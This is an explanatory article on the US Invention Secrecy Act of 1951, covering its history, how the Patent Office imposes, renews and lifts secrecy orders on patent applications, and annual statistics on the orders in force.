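# Invention Secrecy Act orders: how the US government imposes secrecy on private inventions, and whether it could do so for AI

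## Patents, government secrets and the origins of the 1951 Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a US federal law that allows the government to forbid inventors to disclose the contents of a patent application. The Commissioner for Patents, the official in charge of patents at the US Patent and Trademark Office, issues a secrecy order when a government agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. While the order is in force, the office grants no patent, and an inventor who reveals the invention can lose the patent rights and go to prison. An average of 6,115 orders were in force over five recent years, according to Nestor's 2026 law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. Most of them cover inventions by government employees or contractors. Unlike most American secrecy law, the Act also applies to people who worked alone, with their own money and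 without access to any government secret. This is why it comes up when people ask whether the government could impose secrecy on AI built by private companies.

### The patent bargain

A patent is an exchange in which the inventor gives the public a full written account of the invention and the government gives the inventor a temporary right to stop others from making, using or selling it. The patent statute requires a description detailed enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to make and use the invention. This disclosure helps other inventors build on the work and lets anyone manufacture the product once the patent expires, as Gross (2022) explains in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*.

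A patent can be a hazard to a government at war because it explains how to make an invention, which the finished product may not reveal. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 study by the House Committee on Government Operations, gives the example of a copper-based paint that the Navy used on its ships during the Second World War. The paint let ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed, where earlier they had needed to dock about every six months. The Navy's patent counsel told Congress in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of it and defy them to analyze and reproduce it in any reasonable time. He said a patent application for the paint would still deserve a secrecy order because it "is a book which tells the complete story."

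At that time the Patent Office kept applications confidential during examination and published the description only when it issued a patent. Withholding the patent kept that description from the public, but it did not stop the inventor from publishing the idea in a journal or filing for a patent in another country. An effective secrecy power therefore had to bind the inventor as well as the office.

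For its own inventions, the government had the simpler option of not applying for a patent. In 1937 the patent board of the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, chose this option for two inventions by its cryptologist William Friedman.

### What classification covers

The US government ordinarily keeps information secret by classifying it. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the current rules, an authorized official marks information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether the official expects its release to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must concern one of several listed subjects, such as weapons systems, cryptology, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The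 information must also belong to the US government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it.

If a chemist develops a new explosive in her own laboratory from the open literature, her invention does not meet the ownership condition, however dangerous it is. It is not under government "control" either. In these executive orders, that word has meant the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, so the information must have come from an agency. President Carter's 1978 order explicitly barred officials from classifying the product of private research unless it drew on classified information that the researcher had already received, or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The same clause expressly preserved the Invention Secrecy Act.

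Classification has this limit because it rests on executive orders, which are a president's instructions to the executive branch. People outside that branch generally take on duties of secrecy by accepting a government job, a contract or a security clearance. In 1947 an Army ordnance official argued that the government often did not need a secrecy order against a contractor on classified work, because the contract already cited the Espionage Act, the federal law against disclosing defense secrets. Nothing comparable bound independent inventors, and the military often did not know they existed. An Army lawyer reported in 1945 that the only way to find their inventions was to give the Patent Office a list of subjects and ask it to send over matching applications. Congress had to provide both a way to find these inventors and the power to bind them to secrecy, and it did so through the patent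 system.

### Wartime powers, 1917 to 1945

Congress first gave the government power to keep inventions secret in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. If the Commissioner of Patents thought granting a patent might harm public safety or defense, assist the enemy or endanger the war effort, he could order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent until the war ended. The power applied only in wartime, so it lapsed when the war ended.

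Congress revived patent secrecy on July 1, 1940, after the fall of France and well before the United States entered the war. The new statute applied in peacetime as well as in war, and it let the Commissioner of Patents withhold a patent for as long as he thought the national interest required. Inventors could not appeal. They could seek compensation only if they had offered the invention to the government, the government had used it, and a patent was eventually issued.

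Officials soon saw gaps in the statute. An unsigned paper of February 1941 in the military's patent files noted that an inventor could file abroad, send a description abroad or publish at home before receiving a secrecy order. The writer recommended a licensing rule for foreign applications, but balked at controlling the export of technical information that was already public, since that "might seem to be a form of indirect control of the press." In August 1941 Congress adopted the licensing rule and set a penalty of up to $10,000 and two years in prison for knowingly disobeying a secrecy order. In 1942 it extended the scheme for the duration of the war.

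Gross has reconstructed how the system worked. Examiners in the Patent Office's 65 divisions picked out applications that seemed to bear on national defense and passed them to a new internal unit, later called the War Division. Technical staff from four bodies reviewed them there: the Army and Navy Patent Advisory Board, which the two services had set up in 1940, and three civilian agencies that dealt with war production, scientific research and petroleum. A recommendation from any one of the four was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which could take two to six months.

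Both the rules and the officials who applied them favored secrecy. In October 1941 an Army lawyer recorded the Commissioner's complaint that the military board was recommending too few orders, perhaps because it feared later compensation claims. The Commissioner wanted an order wherever an expert had the slightest doubt. The lawyer agreed, and added that one patent issued by mistake might do more harm than a hundred applications wrongly held back. This approach became official policy once the country was at war. Orders extended well beyond weapons to nylon, synthetic rubber and petroleum technology, and in 1944 the Assistant Commissioner acknowledged that many orders covered inventions that did not look patentable.

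Some companies had reason not to mind secrecy orders, because an order delayed the issue of a patent, and a patent's 17-year term then began only when it issued. An official of the Petroleum Administration for War noted in 1943 that many owners were licensing their inventions while under orders, and presumably collecting royalties, with the full 17 years still to come. He worried that the public would eventually object.

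The House Committee on Government Operations gathered figures for the number of orders in force from Patent Office and military files:

| Date | Secrecy orders in force |
|---|---|
| December 15, 1941 | 727 |
| March 25, 1944 | 7,397 |
| December 31, 1944 | 8,293 |
| June 1945 | 8,152 |
| December 31, 1945 | 799 |
| Late 1946 | 1,140 |
| July 31, 1951 | 3,435 |

The total number of orders issued during the war is less certain. In September 1945 the Secretary of Commerce wrote that it was over 12,000. Gross counts 11,182 up to June 14, 1945, in the records of the Army's legal office, and estimates a final total of about 11,200 because the program wound down that summer. The Army's count is probably the better guide, since the Secretary was giving round numbers in a letter. A smaller figure of 8,475 also circulates, but it counts only the applications Gross could identify in the surviving records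 of three agencies. He estimates that the Patent Office issued orders on roughly one in 25 patent applications filed during the war.

The government quickly reversed its policy when the war ended. On August 30, 1945, the Commissioner met the defense agencies to discuss how to release inventions with civilian uses, which the Secretary of Commerce said were most of them. They agreed on a general order that would lift secrecy after 90 days on all applications except those an agency asked to keep secret. Some of those present also discussed a permanent peacetime system and feared that it would drive invention underground and slow technical progress. Gross's results give that fear some support. Companies that had received many orders during the war moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960.

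The general order, which took effect on November 30, 1945, rescinded 6,575 secrecy orders and left 799 in force at the end of the year, according to the military board's history. Gross writes that most of the remaining orders covered nuclear energy. A handwritten Patent Office note lists 8,764 rescissions between July and December. That is hard to reconcile with the other records, since only 8,152 orders were in force in June and the office was issuing few new ones.

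### The peacetime law

H. H. Jacobs, of the Patent Office's War Division, expected that the atomic bomb might soon be the only subject left under secrecy. But within a year the number of orders began to climb. By 1948 the armed services were again drawing up lists of sensitive subjects for the Patent Office to screen against. In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Three weeks later, an internal memorandum recorded that the Defense Department had given peacetime secrecy legislation an "Urgent" priority. The memorandum also warned that Congress might balk if it learned of apparent abuses, such as orders that stayed in force on American applications after foreign governments had published the matching patents.

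The matter was urgent because Congress had tied the 1940 power to the state of war, which in law outlasted the fighting with Germany and Japan by years. A peace treaty with Japan and a declaration by Congress that the war with Germany was over would end the power and allow the patents to issue. In 1950 the Navy's patent counsel warned a House subcommittee that a large body of classified material would be compromised as soon as the war officially ended. Counts of the orders at stake differ. At a second hearing, in August 1951, an Army witness said there were about 2,395, the figure histories often repeat, and a Patent Office witness said very roughly 3,000. Patent Office files from three weeks earlier show 3,435. The House Committee on Government Operations used that figure when it reviewed the period, and it seems the soundest of the three because it comes from the files of the office that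 issued the orders.

Witnesses at the 1951 hearing mostly accepted the need for a permanent law and argued about its limits. Under the bill, peacetime orders would expire after one year unless an agency renewed them. Dr. M. O. Hayes, who had chaired the Navy section of the wartime board, wanted to strike that limit. He calculated that with 3,000 orders, reviewers would have to re-examine ten a day, and the wartime board had tried annual reviews and failed to keep up. Paul Rose of the American Patent Law Association replied that a secrecy order in peacetime was "a drastic thing" and that the government should hire more staff if it needed them. His association did not oppose the bill in principle. Representative Edwin Willis of Louisiana supported the bill but was uneasy about its breadth. He said that members had atomic weapons in mind, but the bill would also apply to paint.

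The Act kept the one-year limit on secrecy orders, except that during a national emergency declared by the President, orders would remain in force until six months after the emergency ended. Truman had declared one in December 1950, during the Korean War, and its effect on secrecy orders lasted until March 1979. The House Committee on Government Operations later concluded that Congress "never set down a rationale for invention secrecy in peacetime." This is slightly unfair, since the House Judiciary Committee did argue in 1951 that inventors develop the tools of war in peacetime, and that disclosure then can do as much harm. But it offered little beyond that, and the emergency clause let Congress put off deciding how secrecy should work in peacetime.

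The House passed the bill without debate on October 4, 1951. The Senate approved it with two amendments on October 20, without a recorded vote, and the House accepted the changes in January 1952. Truman signed it on February 1, 1952, although it is called the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Act kept the core of the 1940 scheme and added a right of appeal and a broader right to compensation.

Secrecy orders, classification and Restricted Data are separate, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Commissioner for Patents issues secrecy orders under the 1951 Act. An order applies to the invention in a particular patent application, and it can bind someone who has never dealt with the government. Classification is a decision by an executive branch official about information that the government owns, produces or controls. Restricted Data is the Atomic Energy Act's category for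 information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material, which is secret no matter who produces it, without an official having to decide that it is. An invention can fall under more than one of these regimes, and can remain under one after being released from another. In September 1970, the Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles that Conductron, a Michigan company, had made for the F-111 aircraft, but the secrecy order on Conductron's patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

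## How a secrecy order is imposed, renewed and lifted

The Invention Secrecy Act now forms sections 181 to 188 of title 35 of the U.S. Code, the title on patents. Section 181 sets out how the government imposes, renews and lifts secrecy orders. In practice, the agency that asks for an order also largely controls when it ends. Section 182 covers inventors who disobey, section 183 compensation, sections 184 and 185 patent applications abroad, and section 186 criminal penalties. Section 187 exempts officials acting within their authority, and section 188 allows each agency to write its own rules.

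### The two tracks of section 181

Under section 181 (*Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* in the U.S. Code), the procedure depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention. The government has a property interest if it owns the invention or has a legal claim on it, usually because it employed the inventor or paid for the work. In that case, only the head of the interested agency has to judge whether publication "might" be detrimental to national security. If the agency head judges that it might, they notify the Commissioner, who must issue the order.

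For a private invention, the Commissioner first considers whether publication "might" be detrimental to national security. If so, the Commissioner must let the defense agencies inspect the application, and everyone who sees it signs a dated acknowledgment that goes into the file. A secrecy order follows only if the head of a defense agency then concludes that publication "would" be detrimental, which is a stricter test.

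An agency that only suspects harm can therefore suppress its own contractor's invention, but it needs a firmer conclusion to suppress a private one. It is hard to know how much this difference matters in practice, because Section 181 does not define "detrimental to the national security" and leaves the judgment to the official's opinion. Unlike the classification rules, it does not require the official to identify or describe the damage, and it does not require the agency to give the inventor reasons.

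The Commissioner has discretion only over whether to refer an application. If an agency asks for a secrecy order, the Commissioner "shall" issue it. The Commissioner cannot impose one on a private invention without such a request.

The statute names the Secretary of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose role has passed to the Department of Energy, and lets the President designate other defense agencies. *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991), a Patent Office description posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the Army, Navy, Air Force, National Security Agency, Department of Energy and NASA as agencies that recommended orders. Requests from within the Defense Department all went through the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board. The Energy Department had a separate right to inspect any application on atomic energy,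 but it still had to request a secrecy order under section 181 to hold back the patent.

### Screening

The Patent Office's Licensing and Review unit screens applications as they arrive, including provisional applications, which are preliminary filings that secure an early date. According to the USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* (2023), a chapter of the manual that patent examiners use, other examiners must also alert the unit if they notice obviously sensitive material, including material an inventor adds later. Under the office's regulations, defense agencies do not get to inspect applications for inventions made outside the United States.

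The best recent figures on screening come from a labor dispute. In 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that effectively barred patent examiners from union representation, on the ground that national security work was a primary function of their part of the agency. The examiners' union and another union challenged the order in court. According to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), the unions said in their motion that 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners screen applications, that screening is an ancillary duty taking little more than two minutes per application, and that about 50 of the 600,000 applications received each year end up under a secrecy order.

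By the unions' own numbers, screening seems to be a fairly large job for the people who do it, although the unions wanted it to look minor. At two minutes each, 600,000 applications take 20,000 hours a year, or 800 hours per screener. Two minutes is enough to identify an application's subject and not much more. The screeners do not have to judge the harm, since they only pick out applications for the defense agencies to read.

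They make that choice using guidance from the defense agencies, mainly the Patent Security Category Review List. The latest version publicly available in full dates from 1971. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, obtained it through a freedom of information request. According to Nestor, the list covers chemical warfare agents and self-sealing aircraft fuel tanks, but also solar photovoltaic generators, inflatable boats and unusual hull shapes that reduce drag. One entry covers any weapons system whose components "would bring about a unique result or results." The government has also released a 2009 version, but it blacked out nearly everything except the headings of the broad groups, such as "Vehicles" and "Power Supply", which match those of 1971.

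The UK patent office has been more open, publishing its own list in 2008 with few redactions. Some entries are as general as "amphibious equipment", while others are technical, such as one on protecting microwave receivers against very high incoming power. Nestor presumes that the two allies watch for similar technologies, and she questions whether the American list needs such heavy redaction. That presumption is reasonable, although nobody outside government can check it. The usual defense of such redactions is the "mosaic theory", the idea that an adversary can combine harmless-looking details into something useful.

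In 1991 the screeners' supplementary sources were three lists. Two of them, the Commodity Control List and the United States Munitions List, are public export control lists, and an American inventor whose work appears on either has some reason to expect a referral. The third, the Militarily Critical Technologies List, was classified.

### The three types of order

The Patent Office uses three types of secrecy order, which the USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* describes in detail.

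| Type | Used for | What the owner may do |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | Unclassified technology with military or space uses that export law controls | Use and disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes, subject to export rules, and seek patents in 18 listed countries |
| Type II | Classified or classifiable information whose owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department | Share the invention under the rules for classified material |
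| Type III | Cases that the other types do not fit, including classifiable information whose owner has no security agreement | Disclose the invention only with the Commissioner's written consent, unless a permit in the order allows more |

Type I is the mildest secrecy order. According to the Patent Office's 1991 account, the owner could make and sell the invention in the United States, and could sell it abroad with an export license, as long as everyone involved knew about the order. Complying with the order amounted to complying with export law. The 18 countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany, have reciprocal security agreements with the United States. The European Patent Office has no such agreement, so the owner must apply to each country separately.

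The Defense Department's authority for Type I orders on private inventions was open to question, because the orders relied on a 1983 law that lets the department withhold unclassified technical data in its possession or under its control. The Patent Office acknowledged in 1991 that the department was applying the same procedures to all applications, including those it neither possessed nor controlled.

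Type II orders treat the application like any other classified document. In 1991 the Patent Office reported problems with these orders. An order gave the classification level but did not identify the classified passages, so the recipient had to protect the whole application. Agencies also sometimes chose Type II because the patent attorney had a security clearance, even though the inventor was not in the clearance system.

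An independent inventor with a classifiable invention gets Type III, the strictest type. A defense contractor under a Type II order can keep developing the invention with cleared colleagues, but the independent inventor generally cannot describe it to an investor, a manufacturer or even a new employee without written consent. The USPTO says, though, that Type III orders "quite often" include a document called Permit A, which relaxes the restrictions.

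All three types apply to the invention itself as well as to the application, so an inventor cannot avoid an order by publishing a journal article or filing a new application on the same subject. If US citizens in the United States learned about the invention before the order, the inventor must tell them about the order and the penalties. If the inventor told a foreign national or someone in a foreign country about the invention, the inventor must not mention the order to that person and must instead report the disclosure to the Patent Office.

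### Renewal, war and emergency

At the end of an order's one-year term, the Commissioner must renew it for another year if the agency reports "an affirmative determination" that the national interest still requires secrecy. An order can be renewed any number of times, and the Patent Office notifies the applicant of each renewal.

In wartime, an order stays in force until one year after hostilities end. The statute also still includes the longer term for declared national emergencies, which kept orders in force without renewal until 1979. Presidents have declared dozens of emergencies since then, and many are still in force, so on a literal reading no current order would need renewal. But the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about its paperwork, still describes one-year orders with yearly renewals. This is probably because the National Emergencies Act of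 1976 lets officials use a statute's emergency powers only if the President specifies that statute.

### Examination under an order

A secrecy order delays the patent but does not usually stop the examination. USPTO staff remove the application from the electronic files, convert it to paper and pass it to an examiner with a security clearance. The office's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) describes a locked vault for these records. If an agency shows that even examination might endanger the national interest, the Commissioner must seal the application, and nobody examines it.

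Otherwise the examiner works through the application as usual until it is in condition for allowance, meaning that the office could grant a patent. The office then notifies the applicant and the agency, and suspends the application until the order ends. If the examiner rejects the application instead, the applicant must still file an appeal to keep it pending, but the appeal board will not normally hear the case while the order is in force. An international application can lapse because the Patent Office will not forward it to the international authorities and a treaty deadline passes. The applicant can still keep the US filing date by completing the steps for a national application in time.

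### Petition, appeal and withdrawal

An inventor can petition the Commissioner to rescind an order. The petition must set out any facts that make secrecy pointless. If someone has already published the same idea, for example, the inventor should attach a copy of the publication. The petition must also identify any related government contract or state that there is none.

The Patent Office forwards a petition to rescind a secrecy order to the defense agency rather than deciding it itself. The Commissioner may rescind the order only after the agencies that asked for it report that disclosure is no longer harmful. Petitions for permission to disclose the invention to a particular person, or to file in a particular country, go through the same process. The inventor can also ask the agency informally which passages are sensitive, and may be able to end the order by deleting them, but only if the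 remaining text still explains how to make and use the invention.

After a denial, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Patent Office. The appeal is the only step in section 181 where someone outside the requesting agency reviews the need for secrecy. The section sets no standard for the Secretary's decision and does not mention court review.

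Few people use these procedures. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), an earlier notice in the same series, projected five petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 to permit disclosure or modify an order, when about 6,000 orders were in force. Most orders cover the work of government employees and contractors, who have little reason to object, so we can't infer much from the low numbers about how independent inventors fare.

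In the United Kingdom, an inventor cannot end secrecy by withdrawing the patent application. Under section 22 of the Patents Act 1977, the comptroller, who heads the patent office, may prohibit or restrict publication of information that might be prejudicial to national security. The Secretary of State then considers whether publication would be prejudicial, which resembles the American sequence of "might" and "would". The prohibition applies to the information and stays in force until the comptroller revokes it. The Secretary of State must reconsider it at least once a year, but secrecy continues if the review is late, whereas an American order in peacetime lapses unless an agency acts. Sections 181 to 188 of the American law contain no rule on withdrawal.

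### Foreign filing and penalties

Section 184 keeps the licensing rule for foreign applications that Congress adopted in 1941, and it applies even when there is no secrecy order. For an invention made in the United States, the inventor needs a foreign filing license to apply abroad, unless six months have passed since the US filing and no secrecy order is in force. Most inventors do not need to ask for a license separately, because filing in the United States counts as a request. The filing receipt shows whether the patent office has granted it.

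Before filing in the United States, an inventor can also ask for a license to file abroad. The office expects about 6,950 such petitions a year, plus 144 for retroactive licenses from people who filed abroad by mistake. A retroactive license is available if the foreign application does not disclose an invention that falls under section 181. Under section 185, anyone who files abroad without a license loses the right to a US patent, with a similar exception for errors.

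Section 186 makes it a crime to willfully disclose an invention while knowing it is under a secrecy order, or to willfully break the foreign filing rule. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, the same as in 1941. A general sentencing law now allows fines of up to $250,000 for individuals convicted of a felony, so a court could probably impose a fine above $10,000.

For most inventors, losing the patent is a more realistic threat than prosecution. Under section 182, the Commissioner may treat the invention as abandoned from the time of the violation. The inventor then forfeits all claims against the government based on the invention, including claims for compensation. Unlike the criminal provision, section 182 does not require a willful act. It also covers disclosures by people in a close legal relationship with the inventor, such as a business partner who has bought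 a share of the invention.

### An example

Suppose an engineer named Anna Reyes uses her own savings to develop a coating that makes small underwater vehicles hard to detect with sonar. She has no government contract or security agreement. Her hypothetical case might go as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2021 | Reyes files a US patent application, which also counts as her request for a foreign filing license. |
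| April 12, 2021 | A screener has matched the coating to a category on the review list, and the Patent Office refers the application for defense review. |
| July 19, 2021 | The Navy has concluded that disclosure would be detrimental. The Commissioner issues a Type III order. |
| July 2022 | The Navy reports that secrecy is still necessary, and the Commissioner renews the order. |
| February 6, 2023 | The examiner finds the application in condition for allowance. The office suspends it. |
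| July 2023 | The Commissioner renews the order a second time. |
| November 6, 2023 | Reyes petitions for rescission. She attaches a new article in which a foreign university group describes nearly the same coating. |
| March 4, 2024 | The Navy has reported that it no longer objects, and the Commissioner rescinds the order. |
| Spring 2024 | The office issues a notice of allowance, Reyes pays the fee, and the patent issues. |

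When the office issues the order, it mails separate letters to each inventor and to the attorney, according to a copy of its guidance on USPTO.report. Until her letter arrives in July 2021, Reyes can describe the coating at a conference without violating the Act, although export law might stop her. The Act bars her from filing abroad without a license before September 1, and the order is in place by then.

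If the Navy had opposed her petition and the Commissioner had denied it on February 5, 2024, she would have had until April 5 to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The appeal would have depended on whether the Secretary thought the foreign article made secrecy futile.

Reyes also loses time, as wartime inventors did not, because a patent now expires 20 years after filing, which in her case is March 1, 2041. Patent Office rules extend the patent's term by the days between the February 2023 notice and the notice of allowance, a little over a year. They do not make up for the 18 months before that, when she could not freely look for investors or customers.

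### Disclosure before filing

Reyes could have avoided the order by publishing first. Section 181 works through patent applications, so the government has no occasion to issue an order until the inventor applies, and an order would do little to keep an already published invention secret. In 1979 the director of the National Security Agency acknowledged that there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if one inventor who received an order had published in an academic journal instead of applying for a patent.

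US law gives inventors a one-year grace period to file for a patent after they make an invention public. Nestor argues that this weakens the Invention Secrecy Act, and that the America Invents Act, whose new rules on filing and disclosure took effect in 2013, made the problem worse. In her view, the Invention Secrecy Act rests on the assumption that inventors file before they disclose, so it misses those who disclose first, whether by accident or deliberately.

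She is right about the gap, but most of it is older than 2013. Her account shows that under the previous law, inventors could publish anywhere in the world and then file within a year. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act with that grace period in place, although the 1941 paper in the military's files had already warned about early publication.

Nestor's further argument that the 2013 rules made inventors more comfortable selling abroad before filing looks mistaken. Under the old law, public use or sale counted against an inventor only if it happened in the United States, so an inventor could sell abroad for years and still get a US patent. The new law also counts foreign use and sale, but allows a one-year grace period.

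Nestor's stronger point is that competition gives some inventors a new reason to disclose early. The United States now generally gives the patent to the first inventor to file, and an application can fail if a rival publishes the same idea before it is filed. An inventor who has already published is protected against the rival's later publication. However, a provisional application also protects against later publications, without making anything public, and it goes through Licensing and Review. The pressure to file early may therefore bring some inventions to the screeners sooner. Nestor has no figures on how many sensitive inventions have escaped screening through early disclosure, and people outside government probably could not collect them.

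The patent laws of other countries also limit the damage. Nestor notes that China and some European countries have much stricter rules on grace periods. The European Patent Convention excuses a disclosure only if it occurred within six months before filing and either resulted from an evident abuse, such as a breach of confidence, or took place at certain officially recognized exhibitions. So an ordinary journal article by the inventor can rule out a European patent. A company that wants patents in several countries has to file before publishing, which gives the US government a chance to impose an order.

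Nestor accepts that well-advised inventors will behave this way, but argues that a preventive measure is not effective if it works only in ideal conditions. That seems too strong, because companies with international markets are a large and important group of inventors. The gap exists mainly for people who care only about the US market, do not know the rules, or do not want a patent, as is often the case for academic researchers.

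She considers removing the grace period for inventions likely to come under a secrecy order, but concedes that this would be unfair unless the government published a usable version of the review list. Even then, the change would affect only inventors who want a patent, not researchers who simply want to publish.

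## How many orders there are and whom they bind

Public figures on secrecy orders come from the Patent Office, which releases them each year in answer to freedom of information requests from the Federation of American Scientists. Steven Aftergood compiles them in the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The table below uses that compilation for 2020 to 2024 and an older edition of it for 2015 to 2019. The years are government fiscal years, which end on September 30. The count of new orders includes John Doe orders, which are orders on private inventions in which the government has no property interest.

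| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | John Doe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,579 | 95 | 36 | 15 |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 49 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2019 | 5,878 | 88 | 2 | 48 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
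| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 row rests on weaker sources. The total and the John Doe count come from *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney. The other two numbers come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web page that must have been updated since its stated date. They are probably right, because they fit the earlier figures. Each year's total equals the previous total plus new orders minus rescissions, so the 2025 total should be 6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543. The same calculation works in every other row, starting from the 5,520 orders that the Federation of American Scientists (2014) reported for the end of fiscal 2014.

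Orders are rare compared with patent applications. With some 600,000 applications a year, the 102 orders in 2025 amount to about one in 5,900. Gross estimated the rate at one in 25 during the Second World War. The examiners' union's figure of about 50 orders a year, which IPWatchdog reported, matches only 2020 and 2021. Defense reviewers also clear nearly every application they see. Schulz wrote in *Government Secrecy Orders on Patents Keep Lid on Inventions*, a 2013 article for the Center for Investigative Reporting, that officials examine tens of thousands of applications by hand each year and refer them to the agencies.

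### Why the total keeps rising

The total has grown mainly because agencies seldom give up an order. From 2020 to 2024 the Patent Office issued 674 orders and rescinded 81. An average of 6,115 orders were in force, so it rescinded about 0.3 percent of them a year. At that pace, clearing the orders in force in 2024 would take nearly 400 years. The office rescinded 163 orders in the previous five years, 77 of them in 2018. Joshua Brustein reported in a 2016 Bloomberg article, reprinted in The Indiana Lawyer as *Congratulations, your genius patent is now a military secret*, that new orders fell at the end of the Cold War and had not recovered by then, while rescissions dropped in the years after 2001.

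In 2014 the Federation thought it unclear whether the growth came from more invention in sensitive fields or from stricter agencies. Later figures suggest that stricter agencies were the cause, at least up to 2023, because the total rose every year without a steady rise in new orders.

The release rate is low even though orders must be renewed every year. By the calculation M. O. Hayes gave Congress in 1951, reviewing the orders now in force would mean re-examining more than 20 a day. The public figures don't show how closely reviewers read each file, but the low rate suggests that renewal is close to automatic.

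The Patent Office's counts do not give the age of each order, but they show that more than 80 percent of the orders in force in September 2024 were at least ten years old. There were 5,520 orders in force in September 2014, and the office rescinded only 244 orders of any age over the next ten years, so at least 5,276 of the 2014 orders remained. Brustein reported that the longest-running orders dated from the early 1940s, and the historian Alex Wellerstein told him they almost certainly concern nuclear technology. Gerald Ross applied for a patent on a jam-resistant radar in October 1977 and received it in June 2014, nearly 37 years later.

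British figures show a similar pattern. Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish* reports that the UK patent office lifted 186 secrecy directions in 2013, but only three to 15 a year from 2018 to 2024, while issuing 34 to 66 new ones annually. The article does not explain the change, but the similarity makes it harder to attribute the American pattern entirely to the wording of the American statute.

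### The jump in 2024

The 356 new orders of fiscal 2024 were nearly three times the number in 2023. By comparison, when the Patent Office issued 143 in fiscal 2011, the Federation of American Scientists (2011) noted that this was the most in a single year since 1998. The Federation's table lists new orders by the agency that asked for them:

| Sponsoring agency | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 55 | 168 |
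| Air Force | 43 | 113 |
| Defense Technology Security Administration | 2 | 46 |
| Army | 17 | 12 |
| Department of Energy | 7 | 1 |
| NASA and DARPA | 1 | 5 |
| National Security Agency | 0 | 2 |
| Foreign origin | 0 | 9 |

The Navy and the Air Force account for 183 of the 231 additional orders. Most of the rest came from the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that reviews exports of military technology. That office had asked for only four orders in the previous five years.

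The mix of order types changed too. Type I orders, the mild ones that track export law, rose from 84 to 145. Type II orders, for classified material held by companies with a security agreement, rose from 8 to 94, and there were nine more under agreements with foreign governments. Type III orders, the strictest, rose from 26 to 102. So the increase was largest among inventions that the Defense Department considers classified or fit to be classified, which are often owned by contractors.

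The cause of the 2024 increase is unknown, and the Federation's table gives no official explanation. A backlog may have contributed. The patent office issued an average of 64 orders a year from 2020 to 2022, compared with 104 a year in the previous five years, which left a shortfall of about 120 orders by the end of 2022. But the 2024 total exceeded the earlier average by about 250, so delayed cases could explain no more than half of the excess. The increase seems to have been temporary, since new orders fell back to 102 in 2025.

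### Government laboratories, contractors and private owners

Most orders fall on government laboratories and contractors, which the Federation of American Scientists (2016) described as "the government silencing itself." This is largely because the review list consists mostly of military technology, a field in which the government funds much of the research. An agency that has sponsored an invention also knows about it before the application arrives, and the law lets it act on the mere possibility of harm.

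Contractors still have reasons to apply for patents. An application secures their filing date against competitors, and a secrecy order does little to restrict a company that already could not discuss its classified work. Brustein adds that secrecy can help a contractor keep information from rivals.

The Federation's phrase fits a Navy laboratory better than it fits some contractors, who may hope to sell the same invention to civilians. Robert Gold developed a wireless technique that reduced interference and made calls more secure. The federal government had sponsored the research and kept the right to use the results, but it gave Gold a share of the patent rights so that he could commercialize it. In 2002 the Defense Department had his patent application put under a secrecy order, which his attorney got lifted five years later. Gold told Schulz that he did not oppose the government's position,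 since public knowledge of covert communication could harm the military. But he said the commercial opportunity had gone by the time the order was lifted. Because the government had sponsored the research, his order would not count as a John Doe order.

The number of John Doe orders, which go to private owners, varies widely from year to year. Nestor gives an average of 15 a year for 2020 to 2024, but no year was close to 15. Private owners received 48 of the 88 new orders in 2019 and nearly half in the next two years, but only one of 87 in 2022 and none of 356 in 2024. From 2015 to 2024 they received 270 of 1,195, or 23 percent. It seems unlikely that private inventors stopped producing anything sensitive in 2022, started again in 2023 and stopped again in 2024. Agencies may have changed how they recorded the government's property interest, in which case the yearly figures are weak evidence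 about private inventors. The annual number was much higher in 1998, at almost 100, according to Schulz.

The table also doesn't show how many John Doe orders are in force. If the Patent Office had lifted none of the 270, they would make up about 4 percent of all orders in force in 2024, and private orders from before 2015 would add to that. The table doesn't separate individuals from companies either. "John Doe" covers any owner whose invention the government has no property interest in, so an order on a large corporation's self-funded research counts the same as one on a retired engineer's invention. The British office does publish this breakdown. Mondaq reports that 48 of its 61 directions in 2024 went to defense industry applicants and one to a private inventor.

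Ordinary patent lawyers rarely encounter secrecy orders. Hansen says none has come up in more than 25 years of practice, and Steven Hoffberg, another patent attorney, told Schulz in 2013 that he had handled one in 23 years.

### What the inventions were

The Patent Office does not break its counts down by technology. When the Federation of American Scientists reported the 2018 figures, it pointed out that the actual scope of invention secrecy is unknown outside the government because the current screening criteria have not been released.

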